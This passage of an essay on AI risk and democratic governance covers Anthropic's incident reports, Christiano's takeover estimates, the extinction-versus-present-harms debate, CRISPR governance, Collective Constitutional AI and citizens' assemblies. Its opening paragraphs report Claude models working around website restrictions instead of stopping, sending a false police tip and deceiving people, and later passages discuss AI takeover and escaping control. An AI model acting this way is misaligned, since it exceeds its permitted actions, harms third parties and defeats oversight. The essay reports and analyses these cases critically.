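A month earlier Anthropic had published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

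These incidents provide much of the answer to Jasanoff's question. The pathway starts with a reward for high scores and runs through a system that treats people as obstacles and deceives them, and the system does not have to hate humanity. The incidents are evidence for Carlsmith's third step. They also resemble the fourth, though the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. They provide almost no evidence about the fifth. The site marked the false tip as spam, people discovered what the agents had done, and METR's October review found the current risk low mainly because the models were not capable enough. However, the known cases are the ones in which concealment failed, so they are a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

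Christiano's case for the fifth step rests on systems that do not exist yet. In an interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AI takeover over the same year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead. In Toronto, he described takeover within three years as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). The 10% and coin-flip estimates cover different periods, and only the 10% allows for some chance that people will slow down.

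Neither figure is a probability of extinction. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider the outcome terrible even if nobody did. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. Wells's subheading changes this to AI "will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim because the most likely of many causes of death can still be unlikely.

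Some of Christiano's reasons would be familiar to Jasanoff. He told Patel that security at the leading labs is too weak to stop the theft of a dangerous system, and that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano, who sits on the board that oversees an AI company, is arguing for slowing AI development and monitoring it, and he does so more urgently than Jasanoff did in 2024.

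### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Nine days after the date on the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models together, published a reply. They said the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Many critics have since repeated the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from such harms.

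*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025), published in PNAS, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, then said how much various dangers worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

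This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Worry about immediate harms was high to begin with, so it had plenty of room to fall, and the sample was large enough to reveal a fairly small drop. But a few headlines may not have the same effect as years of coverage. A person can also be very concerned about both biased hiring software and human extinction, while a Senate committee has limited time for hearings, so one topic can displace the other.

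Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on the present harms of AI. If extinction warnings lead it to give four of them to catastrophic risk instead, six remain and the critics are right. But if the warnings make AI so prominent that the committee adds six hearings on catastrophic risk, it still holds ten on present harms. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by surveying individuals.

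*A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings* (Leach, 2026) examines a series of hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They told stories about AI's past, present and future to support particular kinds of regulation, and cast the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. This supports the Harvard organisers' complaint about who dominated the conversation. It is weaker support for the distraction charge, because an industry witness can steer a hearing just as well by talking about Chinese competition or cures for cancer as by talking about extinction.

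The writers' strike also counts a little against the charge. It began four weeks before the extinction statement and lasted until late September, through the height of the publicity, and the writers still got their limits on AI. Settling the matter would require counting hearings, bills and research grants before and after the spring of 2023, and then making a very difficult estimate of what would have happened without the letters.

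### Power and justice, 2024 to 2026

The program's later AI events have mostly been about who holds power. The Harvard STS Program's *2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a lecture on AI as the "second coming" of surveillance capitalism by Shoshana Zuboff, who studies how companies profit from personal data. The Harvard STS Program's *AI & Democracy Symposium* (2024), held three weeks later, started from the view that technical experts alone can't deal with AI's threats to democracy. In a December 2025 lecture, "Who Elected Big Tech?", the political scientist Allison Stanger called for public coalitions to develop technology on a not-for-profit basis, according to the Harvard STS Program's *2025 Newsletter* (2025).

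By March 2026 the movement that the 2023 organisers had wanted had a name, Humans First. The Harvard STS Program's *The Future Must Be Human* (2026) invited students to a town hall as part of this new grassroots campaign. The town hall's organisers asked how "a handful of billionaires" had come to define progress, and why people around the world accept AI companies' projections as inevitable, which is a question about sociotechnical imaginaries. A student deciding how to respond to Christiano's one-in-three chance would also need to know whether the projections are accurate.

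The program has paid some attention to such forecasts. In February 2026 Jasanoff chaired a talk by Paul Samson, who heads a Canadian think tank on international governance. According to the Weatherhead Center's *Science, Technology, and Society Seminar* (2026), Samson considered five scenarios, ranging from AI that stalls at its present level to superintelligence, and argued that governments must prepare for the whole range. He proposed that countries start designing the building blocks of future agreements now, and warned that without enough international governance they might end up with something more like nuclear arms control.

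The Harvard STS Program's weekly seminar scheduled a talk by Mark Lannigan, who had worked for Senator Markey, for 16 November 2026, the day Patel published the interview with Christiano. The program's *STS Circle at Harvard Fall 2026* (2026) lists the talk as "Whose AI? Whose Justice? Congressional Approaches to a Just AI Future". It was the only one of the eleven seminar talks that autumn with AI in its title.

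## Genome editing and AI: what a public say in the decision requires

The Harvard program's fullest account of how the public could help decide about a technology concerns genetics. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it plausible to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Prominent biologists proposed a worldwide moratorium on doing so, and the US science academies announced an international summit. For many of the scientists, the model was a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the Future of Life Institute later drew up its AI principles. Jasanoff, the bioengineer Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies biology and society, explained why they thought it a bad model in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*.

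### What the scientists left out at Asilomar

The biologists at Asilomar wanted to experiment safely with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying a cancer gene might escape from a laboratory and colonise the human gut. They chose containment, with four levels of physical barriers and three of biological ones. Research continued, and Congress passed no law to restrict it. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, wrote in 2008 that the meeting had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health".

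Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut object to how the Asilomar scientists chose the question. The organisers kept biosecurity and ethics off the agenda and had no participants from the developing world. They also left out the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt they couldn't reliably assess the risks. When companies began to sell modified crops, people fought over these matters and over who owned the seeds. Protesters destroyed research plots, some countries restricted American imports, and one dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy "in private".

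The crop disputes show that people cared about the excluded questions, but not that a broader meeting in 1975 would have prevented the disputes. Nobody was selling modified crops yet, so the participants would have had to guess. Leaving out a risk that nobody could assess was also defensible at the time. The larger mistake came later, when American regulators made the omission a policy by approving releases with little further debate.

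The essay recommends revisiting the question repeatedly, following a model from a 1996 report by the US National Research Council. In that model, people agree on what to study, experts study it, and everyone then uses the results to reconsider whether they asked the right question. The essay criticizes most citizens' juries and consultations as one-shot exercises with a narrow agenda that fail to reach poor and marginalized people.

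They also insist that a society must be able to refuse a technology. Germany seriously considered doing so in 2011, when eleven members of its national ethics council wanted to ban all genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Another thirteen wanted to allow it under strict conditions, and parliament sided with them. Because the people who considered the ban were appointed experts and elected politicians, the case is a better argument for giving such bodies real power than for any new form of public engagement.

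### From an observatory to a summit

The academies' summit in December 2015 didn't satisfy the critics. In *A Global Observatory for Gene Editing*, Jasanoff and Hurlbut (2018) complained that scientists had explored the technical issues while scholars of science and society talked about social norms, and that neither group had learned much from the other.

*Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory* (Saha, Hurlbut and colleagues, 2018) proposed a permanent institution that would collect ethical and policy responses to genome editing from around the world, analyse where they agree and conflict, and hold regular discussions on neglected questions. It would not give policy advice or try to produce a consensus. The proposal also had support from laboratory scientists, including the geneticist George Church and the stem-cell biologist Rudolf Jaenisch, who were among its co-authors.

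The Global Observatory for Genome Editing started work in 2020 and held its own international summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025. The Harvard STS Program counted more than 45 speakers on 11 panels, including people from organised religion, disability groups, civil society and public health. The president of the US National Academy of Sciences gave a keynote, and anyone could watch the sessions online. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* reports that scientific presentations were in the minority and that the organisers spread them across panels with legal, religious and policy speakers, which was a direct answer to the two camps of 2015.

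At the end of the summit, the organising committee called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. Its *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* gives four principles for drafting one: begin with human dignity and the common good, reconsider how innovation distributes benefits and risks, widen the range of questions, and "reimagine the limits of research". These principles could apply to AI as easily as to embryos, but the charter has yet to be written, and no government has to adopt it.

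The organisers had criticised "summitry" in 2015, but their own summit also had some of the faults they had found in others. They picked the speakers, and the committee, not the participants, wrote the statement. The session called "Bringing Excluded Voices to the Table" was a side event. The observatory set out to replace one-off consultations with something lasting, but the program's newsletter calls 2025 the observatory's "milestone final year". Foundations paid for the project, and deliberation that depends on grants can stop when the grants end.

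### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

AI companies have mostly tried something much quicker. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The experiment used Constitutional AI, an alignment method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle. Those judgements replace some of the human ratings used in training. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution.

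*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also kept only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because in pilot runs without this filter many people submitted confused or irrelevant statements. But the filter also removed people who knew nothing about AI and might still encounter it at a benefits office.

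Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

The software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

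score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 98% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 87% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.64 and fails. If 86% of each group agree, overall support is slightly lower, but the statement scores 0.74 and passes.

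*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the method as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair, because the smaller group could block what the larger one wanted. But this protection covers only the groups that the software finds. If 10% of people object to a statement and are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily. Blind users or members of a small religion could be outvoted this way every time.

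The resulting constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Statements that failed included "AI should be an ordained minister" and two opposing statements, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty.

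Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. They scored about the same on language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. So a public process can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

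The participants had much less control over everything around the list of principles:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to build a chatbot at all | Anthropic |
| Who counts as the public | The researchers |
| Which example statements to show at the start | The researchers, who took 7 of the 21 from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution |
| Which principles to propose and support | The participants |
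| Which proposals to delete | The Collective Intelligence Project |
| How many ideas the constitution may contain | The researchers, who matched the 95 in Anthropic's version |
| What to do when two principles conflict | Nobody, so the model had to work it out |
| Whether to use the result in a product | Anthropic |

The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution couldn't give the model that ability. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the moderators also removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. Both proposals concern what AI should be for and who should have it, which Jasanoff would call framing. The moderators had technical reasons, but participants who cared most about such questions had no way to raise them.

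Anthropic called the exercise an "online deliberation process", but the participants did not deliberate in the usual sense, because they voted alone and never discussed their reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding discussion in future. They also warn against assuming their method suits decisions about how a company is run. They published their data and most of their judgement calls, which makes criticism like this possible.

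The experiment has had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a 79-page document, written with help from "various external experts" in fields such as law and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the new document never mentions the public experiment. Abiri credits Anthropic with explaining its intentions openly, but says that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

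Anthropic has since consulted far more people but given them less to decide. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears for AI. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The study may well improve the product. But its participants had all already chosen to use Claude, and they only answered questions, whereas the thousand Americans consulted in 2023 had at least written rules for a model.

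### "Broad societal consensus" and "strong public buy-in"

By contrast, the October 2025 statement on superintelligence would let the public refuse the technology altogether, though it would give them no say over how a chatbot behaves. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

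The organisers of the 2015 genome-editing summit had set a similar condition. They concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in the clinic until "safety and efficacy" had been demonstrated and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application" (quoted in Hurlbut, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2018, *Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory*). They also wanted regulatory oversight.

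The 2015 condition covered clinical use and let laboratory research continue, while the 2025 statement would stop development itself, which makes sense if a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone sells it. The 2015 text also called for judging whether each proposed application was appropriate, so a society could accept editing to prevent a fatal disease and reject editing for height. The 2025 statement's term, "buy-in", is weaker because people usually buy in to a plan that someone else has drawn up. The statement doesn't specify who would draw up this plan or what else people might want from it.

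Hurlbut and colleagues examined each word of the 2015 phrase "broad societal consensus". A "broad" consensus has to span countries that regulate on very different grounds. German law starts from human dignity, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration may consider only safety and efficacy. The issue is "societal" because editing an embryo could change what parents owe their children, even if the edit works perfectly. They also asked what the "consensus" would be about and who would have to share it. They wanted people to agree on what was at stake and which questions to ask before trying to agree on whether to go ahead.

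They also rejected the idea of giving scientists the technical questions and everyone else the ethical ones. The superintelligence statement makes much the same division, with scientists judging whether superintelligence is safe and the public deciding whether to accept it. Yet "controllable" is only partly a technical term. A system that obeys one company perfectly might satisfy its engineers but frighten everyone else. The division does have one practical advantage, because it gives each group a veto. Superintelligence couldn't go ahead if scientists thought it unsafe or if the public didn't want it.

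Neither text explains how to tell whether its condition has been met. Suppose 60% of people worldwide favour building superintelligence but 70% of Indians oppose it. A government that wants to lift the ban will cite the first figure, and one that wants to keep it will cite the second. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) avoids this problem by asking for a 10-year moratorium on heritable editing. The end date is easy to check, but the moratorium would expire whether or not anyone had agreed to allow heritable editing.

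The 2015 condition was also not binding. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, although there was no societal consensus for doing so. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. Relying on punishment afterwards may be tolerable for gene editing, where one rogue experiment harms a few people. Punishment would be useless against a system that had already escaped human control, so a ban on superintelligence would need inspectors who could find a violation before it produced one.

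### Sixty people and three weekends

Citizens' assemblies are one way to find out what people think after they have had time to learn about an issue. Organisers select members by lot, give them evidence, let them question experts, and ask them for joint recommendations. Belgium held an assembly on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Its sixty members met over three weekends between February and April and wrote a report for European policy-makers.

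The panel's members, unlike Anthropic's participants, had time to argue with each other. But negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting. The panel could influence how officials carried out the law and what came next, but not the main choices in it. Jasanoff had warned about such late consultation in her essay on humility.

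A panel that met before the law was drafted, and again a year after it took effect, would come closer to what she and her colleagues want. The panel would also need some power over the outcome. For example, a parliament could promise to vote on its recommendations, or a company could agree not to release a certain kind of model until the panel had reported.

### Is there time?

The obvious objection is that all this takes too long. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If an assembly needs six months to recruit, meet and report, the models would make what used to be a year's progress in that time. The genome project was much slower, taking seven years to get from the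 proposal for an observatory to the call for a charter.

Saha and colleagues reply that people should reject the idea of a race "that leaves no time for deliberation about where we ought to be headed". They add that a consensus might be a temporary agreement to slow or stop some research until people have debated it properly. This is a good reply if somebody can enforce the pause. Anthropic showed in late 2026 that a company can hold back new models, but a pause in releases doesn't necessarily slow research inside the company, which is where METR found the acceleration. A country that stops alone to deliberate may also fall behind. A pause would therefore need the inspectors and agreements that the superintelligence statement lacks, possibly before the deliberation has produced anything.

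An assembly that spends six months on the flaws of a particular model will probably report on an obsolete product. If it instead asks what evidence a company should publish before training a much stronger system, or who should be able to stop the company, its answers could still be useful two model generations later.

### Consent and safety

Alignment researchers worry instead that people can agree to something dangerous. Even if a thousand participants vote for an honest model, training may not produce one. Public enthusiasm could make matters worse if a company used it to dismiss a warning from its own safety team.

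The Harvard group's *CRISPR Democracy* calls scientific reasoning essential to any good deliberation and objects only to letting scientists decide what everyone else may discuss. In *Ethics First*, Jasanoff wants science to move from the "narrow question" of safe use to broader ones about human flourishing. That shift is reasonable for genome editing, since doctors can test a therapy on a few patients and stop. But safe use is not a narrow question for AI that might escape control, because people who lose control of the future won't be able to deliberate about flourishing.

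Safety tests don't settle how much risk is acceptable, just as better estimates of the odds in the Cuban missile crisis wouldn't have settled whether Europeans should accept them. A dying patient and a healthy 20-year-old might reasonably disagree about whether to switch on a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several cancers.

### Who chooses the participants?

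Whoever picks the participants can influence the answer. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reported that most speakers who discussed the subject at the 2025 summit focused on its social and eugenic consequences. The Center's speaker said that including advocates for social justice and human rights leads to "unambiguous calls" to abandon heritable editing. A parent who carries a fatal genetic disease might suspect that the choice of participants had determined the outcome.

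A lottery takes the choice away from the organisers but can miss small groups. If an assembly picks 60 people purely at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 45% chance of getting even one seat, because

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45.

Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, but then they have to decide which groups count.

Saha and colleagues answer that who should take part must itself be open to discussion, including by people from poorer countries and from outside science. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019), in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, similarly call for scientists to reflect on their work with other scholars and with representatives of varied social, political and religious backgrounds. Neither proposal specifies who would issue the first invitation, though someone has to. The most that outsiders can reasonably demand is that the organisers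 publish their reasons for the list of participants, let people challenge it, and change it before the next meeting. Anthropic published its reasons in 2023, but there was no next meeting at which participants could ask for a chance to challenge the list or for changes to it.
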